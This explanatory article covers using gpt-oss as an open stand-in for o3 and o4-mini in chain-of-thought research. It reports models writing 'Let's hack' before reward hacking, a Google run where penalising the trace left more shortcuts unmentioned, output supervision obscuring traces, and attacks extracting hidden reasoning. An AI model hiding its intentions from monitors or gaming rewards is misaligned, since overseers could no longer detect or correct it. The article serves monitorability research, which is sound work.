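# gpt-oss as an open stand-in for o3 and o4-mini in research on reasoning traces

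## What gpt-oss is and what it shares with o3 and o4-mini

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are two language models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on August 5, 2025. Their license, Apache 2.0, lets anyone download them, run them on their own machines and modify them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the post that announced the release, they were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Researchers who study how AI systems reason have a further use for the pair, as a stand-in for o3 and o4-mini. Those are closed models from April 2025: outsiders can send them questions but cannot open them up. Whether the substitution works depends on how much the open and closed models have in common, and OpenAI has documented only part of that.

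All four are reasoning models, meaning language models that work through a problem in a written chain of thought, or trace, before they answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines the chain of thought as the intermediate steps in natural language that a model sets out before its final answer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b's traces average more than 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem on AIME, an American high school mathematics competition. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a scoring rule rewards some of the attempts, and each update makes the rewarded kind of attempt more likely. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* credits this training with teaching the o-series,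 the family that includes both closed models, to try different strategies and recognize mistakes.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which stay fixed afterwards. If the developer publishes them, the model has open weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes at every layer for each token of a text it processes. In gpt-oss, each token has a residual stream, a list of 2,880 numbers that each layer reads and adds its output to. gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers, so a 20,000-token trace produces about 1.4 billion residual-stream values. Anyone who has the weights can record all of these, or overwrite a few during a run and see how that affects the answer.

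### Raw traces and summaries

OpenAI's release post included several raw, unedited traces, and one of them shows how much an answer can leave out. In this example, gpt-oss-120b has instructions not to use the number 5 in any form, and to give a random decimal between 4 and 5 if it must. A user then asks what the word "chive" becomes when "f" replaces "ch". In the trace, the model works out that the word is "five", writes the forbidden word repeatedly, tries several decimals, including 4.6 and 4.9, and settles on 4.73. The user gets a roundabout sentence about a number just under six. Someone who saw only that sentence would have trouble telling whether the model had solved the puzzle, and would not see the discarded drafts.

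Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read the model's reasoning, because OpenAI's message format for the models, the harmony format, has a separate channel for it. Users of o3 and o4-mini get an answer and a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI tested the safety of the summarizer separately, and in the system card gave it 0.95 out of 1 on a measure of how often its output stays within company policy. The summary leaves things out, and outside researchers can't compare it with the trace. The system card also now carries a notice that the system is no longer in production, whereas researchers who have downloaded the gpt-oss weights can keep running them.

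OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20, 2026) gives the company's current reasons for guarding exact traces. Distillation, as described in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), means training a less capable model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Developers routinely distill their own models, but OpenAI objects to outsiders doing it without permission, and traces are what those outsiders most want. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes protected reasoning as the model's internal record for working through a task and warns that extracting it can reveal information withheld from the answer. This extra information makes traces useful for training a student. The safety concern, as summarized in webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation*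 (2026), is that a student can pick up skills in hacking or biology without the teacher's protections. OpenAI also raised national security, since foreign developers could copy American models this way.

OpenAI backed the argument with an experiment, which a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), describes in most detail. A teacher model from OpenAI's current Astra class did programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that users see and one on the full traces, and gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. It tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws. With the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 weighted tokens, the full-trace student scored 36.0% and the summary student 26.2%. On SEC-bench Pro, another security test, they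 scored 38.4% and 30.6%. The gap on SEC-bench Pro had been wider before the reinforcement learning, at 13.3% against 1.5%. But with a small budget of around 16,000 tokens, the summary student did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%.

The reversal may be because student models learn a long-winded way of working from full traces, which helps only when there is room for it. Either way, OpenAI measured how useful a trace is to a student model, which is not quite the same as how useful it is to a person trying to understand the teacher. Still, the result suggests that summaries leave out something useful, which a researcher with only summaries of o3's reasoning doesn't have.

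Extracting the hidden text is hardly practical. 日本時事新聞 reported that in OpenAI's internal tests, attacks aimed at the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Revised usage policies, which took effect the day of the post, explicitly forbid such attempts.

None of this conflicts with releasing gpt-oss openly. In August 2025 OpenAI wanted outside developers and researchers to build and study ways of monitoring traces. It reported putting no direct optimization pressure on the gpt-oss traces, meaning that it did not reward or penalize the models in training for the content of their chain of thought. It had also fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b the way an attacker might and concluded that even then the model stayed below the company's "High" risk thresholds in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. Traces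 from a weaker model are also less useful to anyone trying to copy its abilities.

### Inside the two models

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Total parameters (weights) | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 4 |
| Checkpoint size | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |

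Both models are transformers, the standard design for language models, built as a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which a token can draw on the tokens before it, and then a step that processes each token separately. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same large block of weights in this second step. gpt-oss replaces that block with a mixture of experts, a set of many smaller blocks called experts, and each token passes through only four of them. Training determines which experts process each token, and nobody assigns the experts subjects.

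A small component called the router takes the token's 2,880 activations and computes one score for each expert in the layer. It then selects the four experts with the highest scores. If those scores are s1 to s4, expert i gets the weight e^(s_i) / (e^(s1) + e^(s2) + e^(s3) + e^(s4)), so the four weights add up to one. Each chosen expert processes the token, and the layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs to the residual stream. The other 124 experts in a layer of gpt-oss-120b do nothing for that token.

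This explains the gap between total and active parameters. Expert blocks hold 114.7 billion of the larger model's 116.8 billion parameters, but each token uses only four of every 128 experts, or about 3.6 billion parameters. Attention adds just under 1 billion, and the output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of next token, adds roughly 0.6 billion, for a total of 5.1 billion active parameters. Unlike in an ordinary transformer, two neighboring tokens of a trace can pass through different expert weights, which matters for research on activations.

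The layers of gpt-oss alternate between attending to the full text, up to 131,072 tokens, and attending to a window of 128 tokens. In half of the layers, a token late in a long trace therefore cannot attend directly to the beginning.

OpenAI stores the expert weights at 4.25 bits each and post-trained the models in that compressed form. The larger model fits on a single 80 GB GPU and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, so a university lab can run both. OpenAI has published no layer or parameter counts for o3 or o4-mini. Those models accept images and can crop or transform them while reasoning, whereas gpt-oss handles only text.

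### The documented links

Developers train models like these in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant that reasons, uses tools and follows rules. Most of the documented ties between gpt-oss and the o-series are in post-training.

The clearest similarity between gpt-oss and o3 is their reinforcement learning on chains of thought. OpenAI wrote in the model card that it post-trained gpt-oss with "similar CoT RL techniques as OpenAI o3". The procedure taught the models to reason and use tools, and OpenAI says it also gave them a personality similar to that of the models in ChatGPT.

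In the release post, OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss with a process similar to o4-mini's, in two stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts, and then reinforcement learning with a large amount of computing power. The example texts may have included reasoning traces, but OpenAI does not say. OpenAI's wording also varies within the post. It describes the training techniques as "informed by" o3 and other internal systems, then calls the process "similar" to o4-mini's, and two sentences later calls the techniques "the same" as those behind its proprietary reasoning models. "Similar" is the safer description, since OpenAI also uses it in the more technical document.

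The tokenizer is a more certain link because anyone can inspect it. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The gpt-oss tokenizer, o200k_harmony, has 201,088 entries and extends the one OpenAI uses for o4-mini with extra tokens for marking up messages. Ordinary text should split the same way in both models, which makes it easier to compare lengths. The shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the models are closely related, because GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, uses the same base vocabulary.

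The open and closed models also share some safety training. OpenAI trained both with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. It also trained both to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. Like the o-series, gpt-oss has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, which change how long the model reasons.

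To simulate an attacker before release, OpenAI ran further reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-120b with its internal o-series training software. OpenAI says this software adds new capabilities while preserving the model's reasoning behavior. Evidently the open model works with software OpenAI built for its closed models. However, OpenAI never released the resulting versions, and the model card does not establish that the same software trained the public weights.

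OpenAI says in the abstract of the model card's paper version that it trained gpt-oss with both distillation and reinforcement learning, but the card's sections on pretraining and post-training don't mention distillation. Anthropic has noted that developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so o3 is a natural but unconfirmed guess for the teacher.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

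For anyone comparing traces, the most important unknown is which model or models served as the teacher. Distillation can draw on a teacher's answers, its reasoning, or its judgments of which answers are good. If OpenAI trained gpt-oss to imitate raw traces from o3, gpt-oss would have learned its manner of reasoning directly from o3, and a habit found in its traces would quite likely have come from there. If the teacher was some other internal model, or if OpenAI trained gpt-oss only on final answers, a resemblance between the traces would need a different explanation.

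OpenAI discloses almost as little about the training data. It says it pretrained gpt-oss on a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and post-trained it on problems from coding, math, science "and more". For o3 and o4-mini, it lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. These descriptions would fit most large language models, so we can't tell from them whether the open and closed models were trained on the same problems.

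OpenAI has not published the reward design either. It says it used no rewards aimed at the content of gpt-oss's traces, but it has not said whether it rewarded only correct answers or also brevity, formatting, sensible tool use, or a grading model's approval. Two training runs with the same algorithm can produce very different traces if only one rewards short answers.

OpenAI has not said whether gpt-oss shares any weights with the o-series, but what it has published suggests otherwise. According to the model card, gpt-oss was pretrained on text alone, and training took 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b. The models therefore seem to have been trained from scratch, but OpenAI does not say what weights training started from, and it has published nothing about the starting point of o3 or o4-mini.

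It is fair to call gpt-oss a "sibling" of o3 and o4-mini if the word means that OpenAI made these models by similar methods. The word can also suggest common parentage, which for neural networks would mean shared starting weights or perhaps a shared teacher model, and OpenAI has documented neither.

Whether two models share weights or only a similar training recipe affects which findings a researcher can expect to transfer between them. If gpt-oss and o3 had been trained from the same weights, a pattern in one model's activations might have a recognizable counterpart in the other. A similar recipe doesn't assure that, though it gives some reason to expect similar behavior, such as how often a reasoning trace backtracks or omits a hint that influenced the answer. Even that expectation is uncertain while the rewards and training data are unknown. gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI presents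 as products of one recipe, themselves differ in depth and number of experts. Both have a residual stream with 2,880 dimensions, but a researcher who finds a meaningful direction in one model's activations still has to search for it separately in the other.

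## Checking what training touched the chain of thought

In the model card, OpenAI writes that it decided "not to put any direct optimization pressure on the CoT" (chain of thought) of either gpt-oss model. In the release post, it says it "did not put any direct supervision on the CoT", in line with a principle it has held since launching o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. If OpenAI kept to that principle, gpt-oss, o3 and o4-mini all learned to reason under the same policy, which is a good reason to expect similar traces. But outsiders have never seen the training runs, and what the two statements rule out depends on what OpenAI means by "direct".

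Even a raw trace can show the effects of training pressure, because that pressure changes what the model tends to write.

### Why OpenAI avoids grading traces

The policy exists to protect monitoring, in which a second model reads the traces and flags signs of misbehavior. In research from March 2025, OpenAI found that reasoning models often state their intentions plainly, sometimes writing "Let's hack" before they subvert a task, and that another language model can catch them by reading the traces. It also found that when developers supervise the trace strongly and directly, models can learn to hide their intentions while still misbehaving. A few months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, urged developers to weigh how their decisions affect how well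 a monitor can spot misbehavior from traces. OpenAI cites both in the model card as its reasons for the policy.

Google has since published figures from a training run that accidentally graded reasoning traces. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a penalty on shortcuts that also reached the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not feed into any production model. Words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning during the run, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking (earning the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task) became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run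 where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

The 61% figure counts words, and it overstates how far the model stopped mentioning its shortcuts. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 the model took at the start, it mentioned about 89 and left out about 11. By the end it was taking 126, mentioning about 80 and leaving out about 46. It still mentioned most of its shortcuts, in fewer words, but the number it left out had roughly quadrupled. Anyone who tracked only the suspicious vocabulary would have thought the model was cheating much less.

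This is one small run with an explicit penalty, and weaker or less direct pressure might have a much smaller effect. But it confirms, in a company's own training, what OpenAI had warned of, and it is a reason to read the wording of the gpt-oss policy closely.

### How training shapes a trace that nobody grades

Even if the grader sees only the final answer, reinforcement learning changes the trace. Suppose a model receives a problem p, writes a trace c and then an answer a, and gets a reward R. In the basic form of the method, training changes the weights in proportion to

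(R − b) × [∇ log P(c | p) + ∇ log P(a | p, c)]

Here b is the average reward for such attempts, P is the probability that the model gives to a text, and ∇ is the change in weights that would raise that probability fastest. The trace has its own term, so if the answer earns an above-average reward, every part of the trace before it becomes more likely, including the parts that contributed nothing. OpenAI has not published its algorithm, but any method in this family has the same property.

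"No direct optimization pressure" can therefore mean that the reward R depended only on the answer, but it can't mean that training didn't affect the trace. If a developer subtracts points for a suspicious sentence in the trace c, R depends on c as well. OpenAI says it avoided this kind of pressure.

Rewards on answers can still make traces less candid. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* demonstrates this with monitors that never see the trace, and identifies two causes. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to give safe-looking answers may generalize to writing safe-looking reasoning. Second, a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the trace, through the trace term in the formula. The paper proposes a remedy for each cause, and in two of three test settings the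 remedies made traces easier to monitor than ordinary training did.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to an earlier version of this result, reported in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025). Shah pointed out that the model's shortcut was so easy that it probably needed little or no reasoning, and that a model trained on a single task could learn narrow rules for that task. The effect may be weaker when a model has to reason in order to misbehave, because it can't drop the incriminating text without also losing the ability to misbehave. In gpt-oss, the effect is most likely to appear in refusals, because OpenAI trained the models to give answers that comply with its safety policies.

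A misspecified reward, which scores something other than what the developer wanted, can also make the chain of thought harder to monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds this to the known threats, which already included pressure from monitors, accidental leaks of the trace into grading, and the shared weights behind reasoning and answer. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the rewards for gpt-oss, so outsiders can't tell how well they matched its intentions.

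Length penalties could also have shaped the traces. OpenAI does not explain how it trained the effort settings of gpt-oss, but a common method is to penalize tokens, so that the reward becomes R minus a small coefficient times the length of the trace. Although this penalty depends only on the trace's length, and so falls just outside the usual meaning of direct pressure, it still affects content. A model that has to save tokens will drop whatever it can do without, including remarks such as "the hint in the question points to B". Someone reading the trace can't tell this kind of omission from concealment.

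Some of the published gpt-oss traces read like notes. One contains the line "Must use decimal between 4 and 5 if needed", which has no subject and no article. That would fit a length penalty, but the model could also have learned the style from the many human notes in its training data. Running the same prompts at low and high effort is a more useful check. If the model mentions the hint at high effort but not at low effort, brevity is a reasonable explanation for the omission. The comparison has to account for accuracy, which also changes a lot with effort. On the 2025 AIME problems without tools, gpt-oss-120b scores 50.4% at low effort and 92.5% at high.

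Supervised fine-tuning can shape the chain of thought without any reward. If the example texts include reasoning traces, the model is trained to reproduce them word by word. Distillation from a teacher's traces is the same procedure, except that another model wrote the traces, and the student can pick up habits that the teacher learned in training. If a developer penalized the teacher for mentioning shortcuts, the student could learn not to mention them without ever being penalized itself.

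Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, raises this worry about OpenAI in particular in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. It writes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, so later models may inherit traces that are hard to monitor. A commenter on the review thought that even traces from a well-behaved model could teach a student model that its reasoning should look nice, but guessed that this matters little if the imitation comes before reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss in that order, and the company's safety method suggests that some of the example texts included traces.

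### What deliberative alignment trains on

OpenAI used deliberative alignment to make gpt-oss refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around refusals). OpenAI introduced the method in the post *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company applied it to the o-series.

The process starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. OpenAI gives it requests together with the text of the relevant safety policy, and collects its traces and answers. The model tends to discuss the policy in its traces. A reward model that also has the policy scores these examples, and OpenAI discards the low-scoring ones. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, traces and answers. Learning to reproduce this reasoning without seeing the policy teaches the model both the policy's contents and the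 habit of consulting it. OpenAI states that the chain of thought "is supervised in addition to other model output" at this stage.

Reinforcement learning follows, with the same reward model as judge, but this time the chain of thought is hidden from the judge. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, writes that the judge scores the responses against the safety policy and that OpenAI avoids reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. A model rewarded for its reasoning could learn to write whatever reasoning the judge scores highly.

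A model trained by the published procedure therefore learns from reasoning text during fine-tuning and from grades on its answers during reinforcement learning. The filter makes the two stages more similar than they seem, because keeping the best examples and training the model to imitate them is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of one for each example kept and zero for the rest. If OpenAI filtered partly on the quality of the reasoning, it was already selecting traces for their content before reinforcement learning began, without calling it a reward.

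It also matters which model wrote the training examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) notes that in OpenAI's original version of deliberative alignment the model learns from its own traces, whereas the versions used by several later groups train a weaker model on a stronger model's traces. The study also found that larger teachers were better at safety, so OpenAI would have had a reason to use o3 as the teacher for gpt-oss. If it did, similar refusals in the two models could come from o3's examples as well as from the shared method and policies.

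### Two readings of "direct"

OpenAI's statement holds if direct pressure means a reward or penalty that depends on the trace's content. Fine-tuning on example traces then doesn't count, because nobody grades the traces that the model produces in training. The model card supports this reading, because OpenAI explains the policy there by citing models it had "directly pressured against having 'bad thoughts'", which refers to penalties.

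The history also supports this reading. OpenAI dates the principle to o1-preview, yet in December 2024 it openly announced that it had fine-tuned o-series models on traces about safety policy. Either it broke its own rule within months and then published the fact, or it never considered such fine-tuning to be the direct supervision it had ruled out.

On a broader reading, training is direct if the trace is part of the text that the model must reproduce. Fine-tuning on example reasoning then qualifies, since it specifies the trace more exactly than a reward could. On this reading, OpenAI's statement is too broad if it followed the published method with gpt-oss. The release post is harder to defend than the model card because it denies "supervision", the word OpenAI used in 2024 for what happens to the trace in fine-tuning. The post's qualification "for aligning the CoT" might narrow the claim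 to training that makes the reasoning look well behaved, but this doesn't help much, because deliberative alignment is meant to bring the reasoning into line with OpenAI's policies.

OpenAI may also have changed the method for gpt-oss and left traces out of the fine-tuning, which would make the statement true on either reading. The model card names deliberative alignment but doesn't describe its stages. OpenAI probably meant the narrow reading, but its documents don't show which reading is right or which version of the method it used for gpt-oss.

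For research, the difference between a penalty and an example matters more than the term used for either. A penalty can teach a model to leave things out, as it did in Google's run. Examples mainly teach it to add things, such as a paragraph about whether policy allows a request, which the model may write whether or not it affects the decision. Anyone who studies how gpt-oss refuses should therefore assume that OpenAI taught the discussion of policy as a pattern to copy. Researchers still disagree about what safety training did to the language of o3. The examples may have had less influence on mathematical reasoning, though OpenAI has not said what else the fine-tuning stage contained.

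A partial check is to look for safety policies that gpt-oss cites in its trace when the prompt contains none. It must have picked these up in training. If it cites them often and accurately, in similar phrases across unrelated requests, that would suggest it was trained on example traces like those in the 2024 method. The citations would not show whether gpt-oss or another model wrote those examples.

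### The forbidden word

OpenAI's release post illustrates an unsupervised trace with a conversation in which the developer has forbidden the word "five". Before the question about "chive", the user asks gpt-oss-120b to count to 5. The model's trace mentions the ban and uses the word several times in planning, but its answer counts "1, 2, 3, 4" and "about 4.9". For the "chive" question, the trace contains a complete draft reply that uses "five" twice. OpenAI comments that the model reliably follows system instructions in its output but "will often explicitly disobey instructions in its CoT".

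We would expect a trace to look like this if training had not penalized its contents. If training had punished the forbidden word wherever it appeared, the model would have had a reason to avoid it in its reasoning too, perhaps by writing "the number after four". The example also suggests that learning to obey such rules in answers has not carried over to the reasoning, at least for a harmless rule about a number.

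It is weak evidence about training, though, mainly because of another trace that OpenAI published. The post on deliberative alignment includes a sample from o1, in which a user sends a coded request and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its trace, o1 writes out the decoded message in full, then works through the policy and refuses. This is the same pattern as with "five", and OpenAI had fine-tuned o1 on example traces, so the pattern can't show that gpt-oss was trained without such fine-tuning.

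The example can't rule out a penalty either. Google's penalty made words about hacking rarer, but there is no reason it should have affected the names of numbers. A developer could penalize a model for writing about deception and still often see "five" in its traces. OpenAI also picked the example, and the instruction forbids the model to "say" the word, which a reasonable person might take to cover only what the user sees.

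A larger test would use many forbidden words and some forbidden subjects, and count how often each appears in the trace and in the answer. The results for the two gpt-oss models would need to be analyzed separately. In a similar OpenAI test, where a developer message forbids a phrase and a user tries to trick the model into producing it, gpt-oss-120b withheld the phrase 90.9% of the time and o4-mini 91.2%, but gpt-oss-20b only 66.1%. When the smaller model uses a forbidden word in its trace, it will often use the word in its answer too, and those cases are of little use for studying how the trace and the answer differ.

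The CoTControl benchmark measures how well a model can control its reasoning trace when asked to. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini models generally control their traces better than OpenAI's models do, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro does so better than any other current model. Low control is reassuring for monitoring, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning on request will probably struggle to keep a plan out. But a model's score doesn't show what training produced it.

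### The limits of an outside audit

To verify OpenAI's statement, an auditor would need the code that computed the rewards, a record of what each grader could read, and the fine-tuning examples. Google traced its accident by comparing the beginning of a run with the end, and then comparing that run with a second one in which the grader could not see the reasoning. People outside OpenAI have only the final gpt-oss weights, so they can measure how candid the traces are but can't compare them with traces from an earlier version.

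Developers have broken this rule without noticing, so their intention to follow it doesn't show that they did. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticized Anthropic for such errors and praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding them, partly because o3 described its plans to misbehave so frankly. OpenAI later built a system to detect training on traces, ran it over past training runs, and found that graders had been reading the traces of some recent models. According to Redwood Research, the grader in question scored 1.5% of the attempts in the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, the exposure reached 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models. The companies' own checks were needed to establish this, and frank traces had given outsiders the wrong impression of OpenAI's record,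 though not necessarily of o3 itself.

OpenAI argued that the accident did little harm, because seeing the trace had no measurable effect on the grader's scores and the models' results held steady on the monitorability tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. Redwood mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining concern is about effects too small for those tests to detect. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand graded attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be about 15 attempts in a million overall, too few to move an average score, but the full training run is so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Outsiders can't work out how likely this is, because OpenAI treats the size of the run as commercially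 sensitive. Redwood added that OpenAI's case would not persuade a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

Redwood's review does not mention gpt-oss. OpenAI may have scanned gpt-oss's training and found nothing, or may not have scanned it. Until the company says whether it did, the accurate wording for a methods section is that OpenAI reports no direct optimization pressure on the traces.

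*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes making such reports more informative by dividing monitoring into a sequence of five conditions and having developers report an indicator for each. Developers would choose how to measure the indicators. If several go wrong at once, the earliest in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed. OpenAI could answer most of the open questions about gpt-oss with a much shorter disclosure stating whether the fine-tuning examples contained traces, which model wrote them, and what the filter and the graders had access to.

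Outsiders can't reconstruct the original training run, but with open weights they can train two copies of gpt-oss-20b and compare them with the released model. One copy would be penalized for the content of its traces, and the other would be rewarded only for its answers. If the penalized copy changes in easily recognizable ways and the released model shows none of those changes, OpenAI's account becomes more believable. The comparison would be less useful if all three models looked alike, since the released model might already have been trained under similar pressure, or the new penalty might have been too weak to matter.

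## Collecting traces and activations from gpt-oss

Small differences in setup can greatly change the text gpt-oss produces, even though generating that text is easy. The steps have a fixed order: choosing a model size, formatting the prompts in harmony, setting the reasoning effort, sampling, separating the channels, and recording the activations. A mistake in an early step affects every later one, often without an error message.

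### Choosing a model size

gpt-oss-120b is a better stand-in for the o-series than gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI reports that the larger model comes close to o4-mini on the main reasoning and coding benchmarks, whereas the smaller one lags on tests of knowledge. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses gpt-oss-120b to study how early in a trace the final answer can be read from the activations. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) uses it to study choices in simple two-player games.

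The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, is cheaper to run, and Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model internals, hosts sparse autoencoders for it. These networks break activations down into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. But the advertised 16 GB of memory is tight. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) points out that long contexts need memory beyond the weights, because the model stores a record of earlier tokens for its attention layers. Based on the model's published dimensions, this record takes about 3 GiB at the full context length, on top of a 12.8 GiB checkpoint. A sensible compromise is to develop the method on gpt-oss-20b and repeat the main result on gpt-oss-120b.

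### The harmony format

A harmony conversation is a sequence of messages, with special tokens marking where each one starts and ends. Every message has a role, which can be system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The system message contains the model's identity, the knowledge cutoff, the current date, the reasoning effort and the list of valid channels. Instructions that most chat interfaces put in the system prompt, such as to answer in riddles, belong in the developer message. The date is worth fixing, because software that fills in today's date changes the prompt slightly every day.

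Messages from the model also have a channel. The analysis channel holds the trace, and the final channel holds the answer for the user. The commentary channel holds calls to developer-defined functions, and sometimes a preamble describing what the model is about to do. A preamble can look like reasoning, but it is meant for the user, so a study of traces should count it separately.

In a short example in OpenAI's model card, the system message sets reasoning to low, and the developer message asks for a friendly tone and defines one function, get_current_weather. The user asks about the weather in SF, and the prompt ends with the opening of an assistant message for the model to complete. The model writes one sentence in the analysis channel, "Need to use function get_weather." It then opens a message in the commentary channel, addresses it to get_weather, gives San Francisco as the location,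 and stops so that the surrounding program can run the function and return the result in a tool message. The model would answer the user later, in the final channel. The trace and the call both use the name get_weather instead of get_current_weather, so a strict program would reject the call.

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without its message format, and publishes a library that converts messages into tokens in that format and parses the model's output back into messages. The library is safer than a handwritten template. Even the template on the model's Hugging Face page may be unreliable, because a user's post there, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, lists differences from OpenAI's specification, mostly in tool calling.

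In conversations with several turns, the software also has to remove the reasoning from past assistant turns, as the model card requires. OpenAI's *gpt-oss 中如何处理原始思维链*, a Chinese translation of its guide to raw traces, adds an exception for tool calls. If the model has called a tool and not yet given a final answer, the software should keep the reasoning that led to the call. OpenAI's library handles the simple case, in which the last assistant message is a final answer. According to the vLLM project, which makes widely used software for serving language models, the library misses longer conversations in which the user's program sends back reasoning from several earlier turns. vLLM therefore finds the last final answer and deletes all reasoning before it.

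Whether old traces stay in the prompt affects both the model's output and the activations recorded from it. A later experiment in this field tests the effect on output directly. The first turn's trace is normally absent when the model generates the second turn, so a researcher who joins all the text and runs it through the model will record second-turn activations for a context the model didn't have when it generated that turn.

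### Effort and sampling

The effort setting is a line of text in the system message, such as "Reasoning: low". Hosted services usually take it as a separate parameter and have to insert the line themselves, which can go wrong. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at high effort on AIME 2025 through different companies. Six of them had a median score of 93.3%, but Microsoft's Azure had 80.0%. Azure was using an old version of vLLM that ignored the parameter and ran every request at medium effort, for which OpenAI also reports 80.0%.

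A researcher using Azure that week would have published medium-effort traces as high-effort ones. Comparing average trace lengths for the same prompts at all three settings would have exposed the problem. Requests that omit the setting run at the host's default, which is medium at Cerebras, another hosting company.

According to Mavrin, OpenAI recommends sampling at temperature 1 and top_p 1, which draws each token from the model's full probability distribution without sharpening it or excluding unlikely tokens. Ferraz and colleagues instead took the most likely token every time and, in place of repeated runs, varied the order of the options in the question and which letter stood for which action. That makes a study easier to repeat, but it yields only one trace per prompt, which may not be typical. Repeated sampling is better for estimating how often the model does something. If a behavior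 appears in half of 32 samples for one prompt, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32), or about 9 percentage points, so detecting small differences between prompts takes many more samples.

The token limit needs as much thought as the temperature. Ferraz and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens, which was enough for their small games because only three gpt-oss responses lacked a final choice. On AIME problems, where gpt-oss-20b averages over 20,000 tokens at high effort, the same limit would cut off most traces.

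### Local or hosted

Running the model locally gives a researcher the exact tokens and control over every setting. A hosted provider is easier to use, but may return the reasoning in its own format. *Standardized Reasoning Content*, a post from Mozilla.ai, traces this to the Chat Completions interface, a widely copied OpenAI standard that doesn't define a field for reasoning. vLLM put it in a field named `reasoning_content`, the local program Ollama used `thinking`, and the provider Groq used `reasoning`. OpenAI has asked providers to use `reasoning`. A script that reads the wrong field will find nothing, and may record that the model did not reason.

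Cerebras offers three reasoning formats: parsed, raw and hidden. The raw format is a poor choice for trace research because it joins the reasoning to the answer with no separator, so the researcher has to guess where the trace ends.

Providers also change their setups. Within a week of the first test, Azure's and Groq's scores had both risen to 93.3%, while Amazon's had fallen from 83.3% to 80.0%. Boppana and colleagues sampled their gpt-oss traces through Novita, one of the six companies with the top score in August 2025. That score is reassuring, but it doesn't show how Novita was running the model when they used it. The sampling date therefore belongs in the paper along with the provider's name.

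### Four-bit weights and converted copies

The expert weights average 4.25 bits because OpenAI distributes them in MXFP4, a format that stores each weight in 4 bits and shares an 8-bit scale across each block of 32 weights. Hugging Face's *MXFP4* documentation lists the hardware and software needed to compute with these weights directly. If any of it is missing, the company's Transformers library can expand the weights to 16 bits instead.

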